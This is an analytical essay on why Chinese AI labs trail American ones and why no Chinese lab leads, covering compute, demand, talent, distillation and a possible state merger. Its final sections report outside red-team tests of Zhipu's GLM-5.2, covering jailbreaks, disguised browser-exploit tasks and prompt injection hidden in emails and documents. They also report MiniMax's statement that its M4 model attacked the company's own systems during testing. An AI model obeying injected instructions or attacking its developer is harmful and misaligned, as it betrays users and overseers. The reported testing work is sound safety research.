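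| Ideas and people moving between labs | Weak | Strong |
| Imitation of stronger models | Explains why the gap isn't larger | Weak, except perhaps for ByteDance |
| Preference for applications | Weak | Weak |

### Scarce and divided chips

The chip explanation became more popular after the US restricted chip exports in 2022. According to this explanation, Chinese labs trail because they can't get enough of the best chips, and none has pulled ahead of the others because the chips China has belong to many companies.

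Chinese labs are short of compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had more than all Chinese companies legally owned. White's *Eight Days in China* describes visits to about ten Chinese labs in April 2026. Several were doing a meaningful part of their training in Singapore and other places where they could still use the best chips. ChinaTalk had doubted that chips abroad were much use for large training runs, so the labs may have had more training compute than it thought. The US restrictions of November 2026 could now take some of those chips away.

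Beijing could have created a leader by giving one lab most of the chips. White found that labs received grants and discounted computing, but that the government had not picked winners. In August 2026 the government let both ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips. In INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI Involution*, a panel of business professors says that cities and provinces also compete to build up their own AI companies.

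Compute is divided very unequally among Chinese labs, however, and does not seem to determine which one leads. ByteDance's Seed team probably has at least seven times as much compute as DeepSeek, yet White judged Seed's language model competitive but weaker than the best from DeepSeek and Alibaba. White also reported that ByteDance admitted to gaps, such as in knowledge of obscure subjects.

### Meta, xAI and the limits of compute

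Two American companies also show that a large stock of chips doesn't guarantee the best model. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab and xAI each probably had more compute than any Chinese lab. Yet in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than either company's best model on Artificial Analysis' index.

A commenter on the forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* wrote that Meta and xAI were widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods when training Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. That is only one person's account of a common opinion, but it fits Grok 4, which scored slightly lower than GPT-5 despite probably using far more training compute.

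Anthropic published stronger evidence on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Such progress consists of better ways to design and train models, so that the same amount of computing produces a more capable one. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

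Kimi K3 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Most of the year's Claude models used less than five times as much compute, and perhaps about the same amount. The gap in total compute is much wider. DeepSeek, for example, may have only about 3% as much as OpenAI. Differences in the size of the final training run therefore explain less of the Chinese lag than comparisons of total compute suggest.

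There are two reasons for caution. First, "most" allows for exceptions, and another forum user replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Second, McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other American labs may depend more on compute.

### What is left of the chip explanation

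Labs find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips. At the chip speed and rental price of DeepSeek's V3 run, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about 60 times that, and most of it must have gone on serving customers and on research that never became a final training run. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's bill for all of 2023 at only $433 million. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

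A simple formula gives an idea of how much a shortage of research compute could matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress depends on both researchers and the chips they have for experiments:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose DeepSeek and OpenAI had equally productive research staff and used the same share of their chips for experiments. With 3% of OpenAI's compute, DeepSeek would progress at about 21% of OpenAI's speed (0.03^0.45). A lab with a quarter of OpenAI's compute would progress at 54% of its speed. The exponents are assumptions, and the formula leaves out anything a lab learns from its rivals. But the formula shows how a chip shortage could hold China back even if better methods matter more than bigger training runs.

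Some methods are also hard to discover without a lot of compute, because they help large models much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A lab that had only enough compute for the small run might drop the idea.

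The same formula makes it harder to explain why ByteDance's lab, Seed, has not pulled ahead. With seven times as much compute as DeepSeek and equally good researchers, Seed should make progress 2.4 times as fast. Seed may use much of its compute for other purposes, especially video, and rivals with fewer chips can use what other labs have already discovered. The chip explanation still accounts for much of the gap with the United States, but within China it mainly explains why no start-up can outspend everyone else.

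### Weak demand for paid software

American labs sell access to their models and spend the revenue on computing power to build better ones. Chinese labs have trouble starting this cycle because few Chinese customers pay for software.

Low wages are one reason. Suppose an AI tool costs $50 a month and saves an employee five hours of work. At a company that pays $40 an hour, those hours are worth $200, so the tool is worth buying. At $8 an hour they are worth $40, and the company would lose money on it. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, the economists Guo and Xu (2026) apply this reasoning to the whole economy. High American wages create demand for automation in every industry, including research, whereas China has high unemployment, falling prices and more production capacity than it can use.

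TMTPost interviewed 24 developers, investors and moderators of AI communities in 2025 and found other reasons. Many Chinese companies have poor computer systems, so getting an AI tool to work with them can cost more than the tool would save. Consumers grew up with free phone apps that combine many services. One developer's AI product attracted tens of thousands of users in China in a month, but fewer than ten paid. A similar product abroad earned millions of dollars in three months. Kling, a Chinese video generator, gets more than 70% of its revenue from other countries.

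TMTPost also calculated that North American consumers are three to four times as willing to pay as Chinese consumers, and that North American companies' average procurement budgets are nearly ten times as large. These ratios are rough at best. A note to the English translation corrects the article's figure for investment in Chinese AI, which was about forty times too high.

Free alternatives make it even harder for labs to charge for their models. Anyone in China can use DeepSeek's chatbot for free, and a company with its own servers can download a strong open model. A lab that raises its prices may lose customers to a competitor that gives away something nearly as good. The Chinese word for such exhausting competition is *neijuan*, or "involution". Ming Liao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong told the INSEAD panel that China probably doesn't need so many language models, but that the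 companies that survive could be very strong competitors abroad.

Moonshot has partly escaped the problem by selling to foreign customers. White reports that its annual recurring revenue passed $200 million in April 2026, but Anthropic's was already about 70 times that in February.

Weak demand helps explain why no Chinese start-up has become another Anthropic. A start-up without much revenue has to keep asking investors for money, and investors in China have divided their money among several labs. Weak demand also explains a little of the gap with the United States, although more revenue would not exempt a lab from the export controls.

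ByteDance's other businesses are so profitable that it can outspend every other Chinese lab without selling any AI subscriptions. Customers' unwillingness to pay therefore can't explain why ByteDance hasn't pulled ahead.

### Ideas and people that move between labs

When a Chinese lab finds a better method, its rivals often have it within months. DeepSeek's early openness is the most famous example, and White found that many labs had adopted its method of training models by comparing groups of answers. DeepSeek has also learned from others. For V4, it used Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training that Moonshot had improved and popularized. ByteDance, the Chinese company with the most compute, created VERL, a free software package for reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team, one of its main rivals, relies on it.

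Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former DeepSeek researchers now lead work at ByteDance's Seed and Xiaomi's MiMo, according to Tech Buzz China, which has traced the careers of leading Chinese AI researchers. Many of these researchers knew each other, or at least had the same teachers, before they became competitors. Tsinghua University has 27 links to the researchers in Tech Buzz China's data, more than the next three universities combined. Their most common past Western employer is Microsoft Research Asia, which is in Beijing. In Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, Zhejiang University's alumni form a similar network. White describes evenings at which researchers from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Ant Group, the payments company, sat at the same table.

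New labs can also recruit people straight from university. According to Tech Buzz China, about 605 people finished AI doctorates in China in 2025, almost eight times as many as in 2015, and about 79% of those trained in China stay there. Most of the researchers White met were young, with an average age of about 25.

Chinese AI teams are small by American standards. Qwen3 has 177 credited contributors, while Meta's Llama 3 has about three times as many and Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000, according to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*. DeepSeek has about 300 people in total, according to White. If a few hundred people can build a leading model, a rich newcomer like Xiaomi can assemble a team quickly, and a lab can gain a large part of a rival's knowledge by hiring even a handful of its experienced people.

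Researchers change jobs in the United States too, which may be one reason several American companies keep taking the lead from one another. Many of the first publicly known hires at Meta's superintelligence lab came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. The two countries probably differ more in how much their labs publish. A Chinese lab's rivals can read its papers and download its model, whereas a rival of OpenAI or Anthropic may have to hire someone who knows how that company's models work.

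Some knowledge does stay inside Chinese labs. White found that they often kept new features in private versions of shared software. Every lab had built its own system for reinforcement learning and considered it an important advantage. At one company, two teams working on the same problem wouldn't show each other their intermediate results. Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, so a method that stayed secret might have given Moonshot a longer lead. But MiniMax, which also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, caught up in 41 days.

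A leader can also lose its place by slowing down. DeepSeek made about one major release a month for 18 months, but released much less after May 2025. Interconnects argued that this slowdown let other labs close the gap.

None of this explains why China trails. Sharing should help Chinese labs as a group, since each one can build on the others' work instead of repeating it. They also follow American research closely. The researchers White met read X every day, although China blocks it. Openness may put China at a disadvantage, because American labs can use Chinese discoveries while keeping their own secret, but the chip shortage probably matters much more.

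### Imitation of stronger models

American labs say that Chinese competitors have been distilling American models by training their own models on the outputs. If they are right, distillation could explain how labs with so few chips stay within months of the frontier.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign.

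| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |

The Alibaba figure comes from *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), and the others come from *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. In September, several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven labs, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

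China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless. It said developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba did not immediately comment on Anthropic's accusation. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" that others needed to climb (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

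Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, which labs often use to make smaller versions of their own models. It accuses the Chinese labs of using fake accounts, breaking its terms of service and accessing Claude from countries where it doesn't sell it. The ministry's point that distillation is common doesn't address those accusations. However, the figures are Anthropic's own, and the company competes with the labs it accuses.

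Nobody has measured how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Distillation lets a lab learn a skill from a stronger model without repeating all the experiments that produced it, which would matter most to a lab with few chips. But the lab has to wait until the stronger model exists and it can get access. Distillation could therefore help explain why Chinese labs stay close behind the American ones and rarely pass them. Brookings considers it only part of the explanation, because Chinese labs have also published innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

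Imitation is a weaker explanation for why the Chinese labs are so close to each other. Learning from Claude might make their models more alike, but the labs accused of copying the most weren't the most successful. MiniMax allegedly had almost 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet their best models had the same score on Artificial Analysis' index in June. Zhipu, which Anthropic had not named in its February or June accusations, scored seven points higher than both. The number of exchanges is a crude measure, though, because a model may learn more from a small set of well-chosen answers than from millions of ordinary ones.

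ByteDance may be an exception. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers in 2023 from distilling rivals' models, accepting that progress would be slower. As of early August 2026, it was the only major Chinese lab that Anthropic had not accused of distillation, according to Stan, and several smaller labs on Anthropic's list had overtaken it. If the report about the ban is right, the lab with the most compute gave up a shortcut that rivals with less compute used. That could help explain why ByteDance isn't ahead, but it differs from the other labs in many other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

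American labs' tighter defences against distillation may eventually provide a better test of its effects. The gap between the best American and Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis' index grew in late 2026, but new American models alone could have caused that.

### Applications before general intelligence

The last explanation is that Chinese companies care more about useful products than about building artificial general intelligence, so none of them risks the enormous investment needed to lead. Brookings describes Chinese developers as competing mainly to make AI efficient, win users and put AI into cars, phones and robots. The government encourages this through its national "AI Plus" programme, which promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, education and science.

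In 2025, TMTPost's interviewees similarly complained that the internet companies cared most about whether AI would protect their existing traffic and share prices. TMTPost added that the companies seemed keener on share buybacks and dividends than on AI infrastructure. That criticism is now out of date, because by 2026 Alibaba and Tencent were spending more on AI than their current earnings could cover.

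This explanation also does not easily account for the companies that do want to build general intelligence. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions, and both of their companies have held the Chinese lead, but neither kept it. If a lack of ambition explained why no lab has pulled ahead, one of these two should have pulled ahead of the less ambitious labs.

Chinese labs may focus on applications partly because they are behind. A company that can't get enough chips to compete for first place has good reason to work on products that need fewer. Brookings itself attributes China's approach partly to export controls and a lack of money.

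The explanation fits ByteDance better than any other company. Its video model, Seedance, which the company uses in its own editing app, accounts for more than 80% of China's AI-video market by daily computing use, according to Tech Buzz China. ByteDance's AI lab, Seed, has put people and chips into video, speech and the Doubao assistant as well as its main language model. White found that people at other labs still considered Seed the organisation to beat.

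## What a field without a leader means for the AI race

Having many labs and no clear leader could help China in the AI race or hurt it. Each lab is another chance of a breakthrough, and if one fails, others can carry on. But the labs also have to share the country's chips, researchers and customers, and a frontier model needs a lot of all three.

### The case for many labs

Gul argues that because Chinese AI is spread across many companies, one or two could make serious mistakes and China would still be at the frontier. Events of the past 18 months support this. After May 2025, DeepSeek released much less, and Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu took turns in the lead.

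Gul also thinks a large field makes surprises more likely, because strong models can come from companies that few foreigners are watching. Xiaomi's MiMo models accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of their launch. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba in July 2026 seemed to cut the American lead from months to weeks, which surprised many people in Washington. Later, broader measurements put Moonshot's model about five months behind.

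It is hard to guess which lab will be next. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines several ways a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos might appear. It uses a fictional Zhipu model, but says the real one could come from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other lab. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that some Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. If seven labs had equal and independent chances of reaching that score, each would have only a 17% chance, so someone watching a single lab would probably miss the event.

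### The case for fewer, larger labs

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, holds the opposite view, that what counts is how much compute a country puts into a single project. Its *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of about five to one. But Google alone had about 15% and DeepSeek barely 1%, a ratio of about 15 to one.

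The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024) similarly argued that although smugglers can bring in plenty of chips, the export controls still make it hard for one company to build a large, tightly connected data centre and train a single model in it for three months or more. Meituan's training run on more than 50,000 Chinese chips shows that such clusters are now possible in China, although the resulting model was far from the frontier. Epoch AI adds that Huawei's chips are divided among many developers and tend to have many defects.

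Some Chinese researchers are also pessimistic. At a summit hosted by Tsinghua University, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute. Speakers there put Chinese labs' chance of overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at below 20%, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

The competition uses up money and staff as well as chips. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes companies that destroy each other's profit margins and hire each other's researchers instead of training new ones. In May 2026 DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4 Pro by 75%, which put more pressure on rivals' prices.

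Small labs have some advantages in research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a lab with few chips has more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, whereas a failed experiment in a very large training run wastes more compute. But testing such ideas at scale also takes chips.

The United States also gets some of the benefits of variety. It has three leading labs and several others close behind, each with much more compute than a typical Chinese lab. Gul's image of a Chinese swarm facing one or two American champions therefore exaggerates the difference.

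### A simple model of the best lab

A small calculation gives an idea of how much extra labs help. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each Chinese lab trails the American frontier by somewhere between 4 and 12 months, with every value equally likely, and that one lab's lag has no connection with another's. The country's lag is that of its best lab. With n labs, it averages:

4 + 8 ÷ (n + 1) months

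Most of the benefit of having more labs comes from the first few. One lab would trail by 8 months on average, the best of three by 6, and the best of seven by 5. Going from seven labs to twelve would shorten the lag by less than another half month.

The same calculation supports Gul's point about failure. If the best of seven labs closed, the next one would trail by 6 months on average, so China would lose one month. It would lose two months if the best of three closed.

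There is less support for the idea that having many labs makes China unpredictable. More labs make it harder to predict which one will build the next strong model, but the timing becomes easier to predict. With one lab, China's lag would fall between 4.8 and 11.2 months eight times out of ten. With seven, that range would narrow to between 4.1 and 6.2 months.

All of this assumes that an extra lab takes nothing away from the others. Suppose instead that the labs divide a fixed supply of chips equally, and that each halving of a lab's compute adds a certain number of months to its lag. The table shows the average lag of the best lab.

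| Number of labs | No added lag | Half a month per halving | One month per halving | A month and a half per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

At about one month per halving, dividing the chips makes almost no difference. Above that, China would do better with one lab.

The effect of halving a lab's research compute is hard to estimate. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, a lab with half as much compute works at about 73% of the speed, so it would lose more than three months of progress a year if it learned nothing from others. That loss would easily outweigh the benefit of having seven labs. But ByteDance has much more compute than DeepSeek and is not ahead of it, which suggests that the loss within China is much smaller, probably because labs with few chips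 learn from other labs' experiments.

The labs' lags may also rise and fall together, because the pressures Ahmed describes, such as export controls, affect most labs at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every lab has the same lag and a 50% chance that the lags are independent. The best of seven labs would then trail by 6.5 months on average instead of 5. If each halving of compute also added half a month to the lag, the average would be 7.9 months, almost the same as for a single lab.

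The ECI scores are weak evidence that the lags move together. Among four Chinese companies compared at three dates between December 2025 and June 2026, the gap between first and third equaled 1.5 to 2.4 months of progress at the frontier. In this model, four independent labs would have an average gap of 3.2 months between first and third. But a narrower range of lags would also make the gap smaller, so the scores can't show which explanation is right.

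China had many more strong labs in 2026 than in 2023, yet its best model was still usually five to eight months behind the best American one. The additional labs may have kept the lag from growing as American labs sped up.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

If the problem is that chips are divided among labs, the government could try to combine the labs. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed fictional forecast published by the AI Futures Project, gives the best-known account of such a merger.

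In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the leading American company. China's political leader has long preferred factories to software but gives in to officials who warn about the race to AGI. The government starts to nationalise AI research, first by making companies share information. Over the following year, the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent and pool their methods, data and chips.

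In the scenario, as reposted by the forum user Manuel, the government also builds a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, with secure housing for the researchers. The group soon controls almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the site. It ends up with 10% of the world's AI compute, about as much as one top American lab. China still falls behind on methods because its weaker models help less with research, and in early 2027 it steals an American model.

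*Why America Wins* defends the merger after readers objected that China had been underestimated. It assumes that China would put two-thirds of its compute into one project while American compute stayed scattered. The Chinese project would then have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20% for the leading American company. The paper calls these assumptions generous to China, since it also assumes that China would complete most of the merger by 2027 and that the United States would enforce its export controls poorly.

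The scenario was roughly right about China's lag in mid-2026 and about its share of the world's compute, which may have been around 14% counting smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. But the merger in the scenario did not happen, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu remained separate companies with their own investors.

The AI Futures Project has since revised other parts of the scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It also found that the top American companies were no more than two months apart, whereas the scenario had put the leader three to nine months ahead. The review covered only 2025, so it did not grade the Chinese merger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, argued that AI was by then speeding up AI research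 five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

### What Beijing has done instead

The Chinese government has spent 2025 and 2026 encouraging companies to use AI and to build a domestic supply of chips. Its AI Plus plan, announced in August 2025, aims to bring AI into six critical sectors and complete an AI-powered industrial revolution within about a decade, according to Transformer's *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*. A related programme covers manufacturing. The latest five-year plan makes "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, a target industry, as Brookings notes. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant in technology, according to Lin.

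Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy and are not trying to achieve AGI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes AGI as a top priority of an increasingly centralised planning system. Johnson cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry have backed since 2020, as evidence.

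Both descriptions can be true, because the state can fund research institutes while leaving the frontier to companies. The state also backs other approaches to AI. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are working with a local development zone in Wuhan on AI that learns by acting in real surroundings, and there are plans to extend the project nationwide. Such a project adds a competitor without changing the existing labs.

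Local governments, which want their own successful companies, provide much of the public money and help keep the field large. Lin writes that more than thirty provincial governments are backing rival AI companies, sometimes in one another's territory. Anhui's AI plan gives competition with other regions as its reason for investing. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan ($7.1 million) for a foundation model trained on more than 10 billion tokens, and several cities hand out vouchers for computing time, according to Qian.

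The government is trying to get more out of the computers China already has. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* cites an estimate by a state-backed think tank that cloud utilisation is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. State-owned companies and government agencies have often bought their own machines instead of renting from cloud companies. This has left China with many small data centres that compete for the same chips and use them less efficiently. Moving that work to large clouds would free some capacity without merging any labs.

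There is no public sign of a push to merge the leading labs. Even the H200 chips that Beijing let in went to two rival companies rather than a single national project.

Beijing could still change its mind. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that since 2017 Chinese policy has alternated between control and growth, depending on how strong the leadership believed China to be. A much larger American lead might persuade Beijing that competition among companies had failed. Lin thinks the government has the legal power to make companies obey, but describes it as struggling to impose order on the industry.

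### What pooling the chips would achieve

The table uses ChinaTalk's estimates for the end of 2025 to roughly compare several possible pools with OpenAI, which then had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

| What the project would control | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| All chips available to Chinese companies, including those rented abroad | 2,842,000 | 163% |
| All chips in mainland China | 1,816,000 | 104% |
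| Half the chips in mainland China | 908,000 | 52% |
| Half the foreign-made chips from legal imports and smuggling | 456,000 | 26% |

The top row is out of reach, because the government can't easily take over computers in Malaysia or Singapore.

The second row would require switching off much of the Chinese internet, because the same chips run the country's apps and cloud services. OpenAI also uses part of its compute to serve customers, but it has no shopping sites or video apps to run. Even half of the mainland total is an ambitious goal, and it is close to the share that the merged group controls in *AI 2027*.

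The project would then have to make chips from different makers work together, and a training run that mixed them would repeatedly have to wait for the slowest chips. In October 2025 Chinese developers used domestic chips mainly to run finished models and were only starting to train models on them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). A project that relied on foreign chips would have about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI.

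The chips are also spread across many sites, and a large training run works best when its chips are close together. Huawei designed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD to link up to 8,192 of its new chips into one system, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). That helps with chips Huawei has yet to deliver, but moving chips already installed would take them out of service for a while. Scattered chips are still useful for experiments, so a merged project could run its final training at one or two large sites and its experiments at the others.

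Getting the owners to work together may be harder than pooling their chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent bought their chips to run their own businesses and would have to hand them to a project shared with their main competitors. Zhipu and MiniMax have public shareholders. Provinces would lose companies they have paid to attract. Researchers might also leave. The AI Futures Project expects many would quit if a government moved them to a secure base and took away their phones.

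If the government overcame all this and the project got half the mainland's chips, the project would have about twice as much compute as ByteDance's lab under the illustrative shares used earlier. By Tadepalli's formula, it would make progress at about 75% of OpenAI's speed, compared with 54% for a lab with a quarter of OpenAI's compute. Over a year, the difference is about two and a half months of progress at OpenAI's speed.

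In the best-of-seven illustration, replacing seven independent labs with one sets progress back three months. On these invented numbers, the merged lab would catch up with where the separate labs would have been after a little over a year, and be ahead after that. This estimate leaves out the disruption of the merger, which could easily take up the first year, and the savings from no longer running the same experiment in seven places.

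The comparison with OpenAI is also getting worse for China. The Center for Technology & Statecraft's forecast for the end of 2026 works out to at least 3.6 million H100-equivalents each for OpenAI and Anthropic, since a B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100. Adding Huawei's expected 2026 output would bring half of the mainland total to about 1.35 million, or no more than 37% of what either company would have. Other Chinese chips and new smuggling would raise the Chinese figure somewhat. A merger would create a clear Chinese leader, but one with much less compute than its American rivals.

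### If AI speeds up AI research

A five-month lag matters more when AI progress is faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these figures that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

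Suppose an American lab moves at 1.7 times the old pace while the best Chinese lab, now 5 months behind, stays at the old pace. After a year, the gap in ability would grow from 5 to 13.4 months of progress at the old pace. But the lag is usually measured by how long ago the American lab had the Chinese lab's current ability, and that would grow only from 5 to about 8 months. People who read headlines about a lag of a few months could miss that the gap in ability had nearly tripled.

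This example assumes that Chinese labs get no speed-up, which is too pessimistic. They have capable models of their own and can use American ones when they get access. Their speed-up will depend partly on chips, because the AIs doing the research need chips to run on. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to compute, the two exponents in Tadepalli's formula add up to one, and progress becomes proportional to compute.

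| Share of OpenAI's compute | Example | Speed with human researchers | Speed with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | DeepSeek | 21% | 3% |
| 25% | ByteDance's lab, under the illustrative shares | 54% | 25% |
| 52% | A project with half the mainland's chips | 75% | 52% |

The last column is an extreme case, and it ignores what a lab learns from others. It shows why the argument for a merger would become stronger if AI took over research. China's supply of young researchers and the many separate teams they form would matter less, while the division of chips among labs would matter more. The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which having a thousand times as many top researchers, with no extra chips, would make progress only 25 times faster.

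Leaks could keep the labs closer together than these figures suggest. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. A stolen recipe would let Chinese labs skip much of the research, but they would still need chips to train the model and run thousands of copies. If seven labs each had a seventh of the chips, each could run only a seventh as many copies as a merged project, and would benefit only from its own copies' discoveries unless the labs shared them.

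## What it means for safety and international agreements

The number of capable labs matters for safety because a dangerous model does the same harm whichever company releases it. Each lab has to take its own precautions, and the risk to everyone depends largely on the least careful one. If each lab independently has a 5% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 14% with three labs, 30% with seven, and 46% with twelve.

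These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all labs as equally dangerous. A lab well behind the frontier adds less risk, since other companies' models can already do whatever its models can. Labs also follow the same laws and copy each other's methods, so their mistakes are not fully independent.

Most Chinese labs publish their weights, which makes a mistake much harder to correct because a lab cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer would not have seen the attack. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations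 that publish the weights of powerful models.

Chinese labs' lag behind American companies reduces this danger. When a Chinese lab publishes a model, an American company has usually had an equally capable one for some months. Software makers have had that time to use the American model to find and fix flaws in their own products, though they get less time as the lag shrinks.

### What the labs have promised

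At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep within limits. Zhipu was the only Chinese company. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed a Chinese industry association's separate commitments on safety testing and dedicated safety teams.

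American labs were quicker to turn their promises into published plans. By December 2025, METR had found frontier safety policies at twelve companies, none of them Chinese. In that month's AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind got grades around C. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades around D, as did the American labs Meta and xAI. The gap between the top three labs and the rest was larger than the gap between the two countries. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it may underrate a lab that tests its models but publishes little about the results.

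Some Chinese labs became more cautious in late 2026. DeepSeek published a risk policy around the start of December, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026). MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version of M4 and offered them only to approved Chinese research institutions. The company said that during testing M4 had broken published encryption schemes, found serious unknown flaws in widely used software and attacked MiniMax's own systems. Ma was writing for the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible. DeepSeek's policy is also only a week old, so there is no record yet of how the company applies it.

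### What outside testers found

CAISI tested whether Zhipu's GLM-5.2 would refuse harmful requests, starting with 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

However, GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks whose malicious purpose was not obvious. These tasks involved developing working attacks on a browser over as many as 300 steps. The model also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

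In another test, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they would hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an assistant. None of the public attacks succeeded. When an automated system kept improving the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weights models but not as long as the closed American ones.

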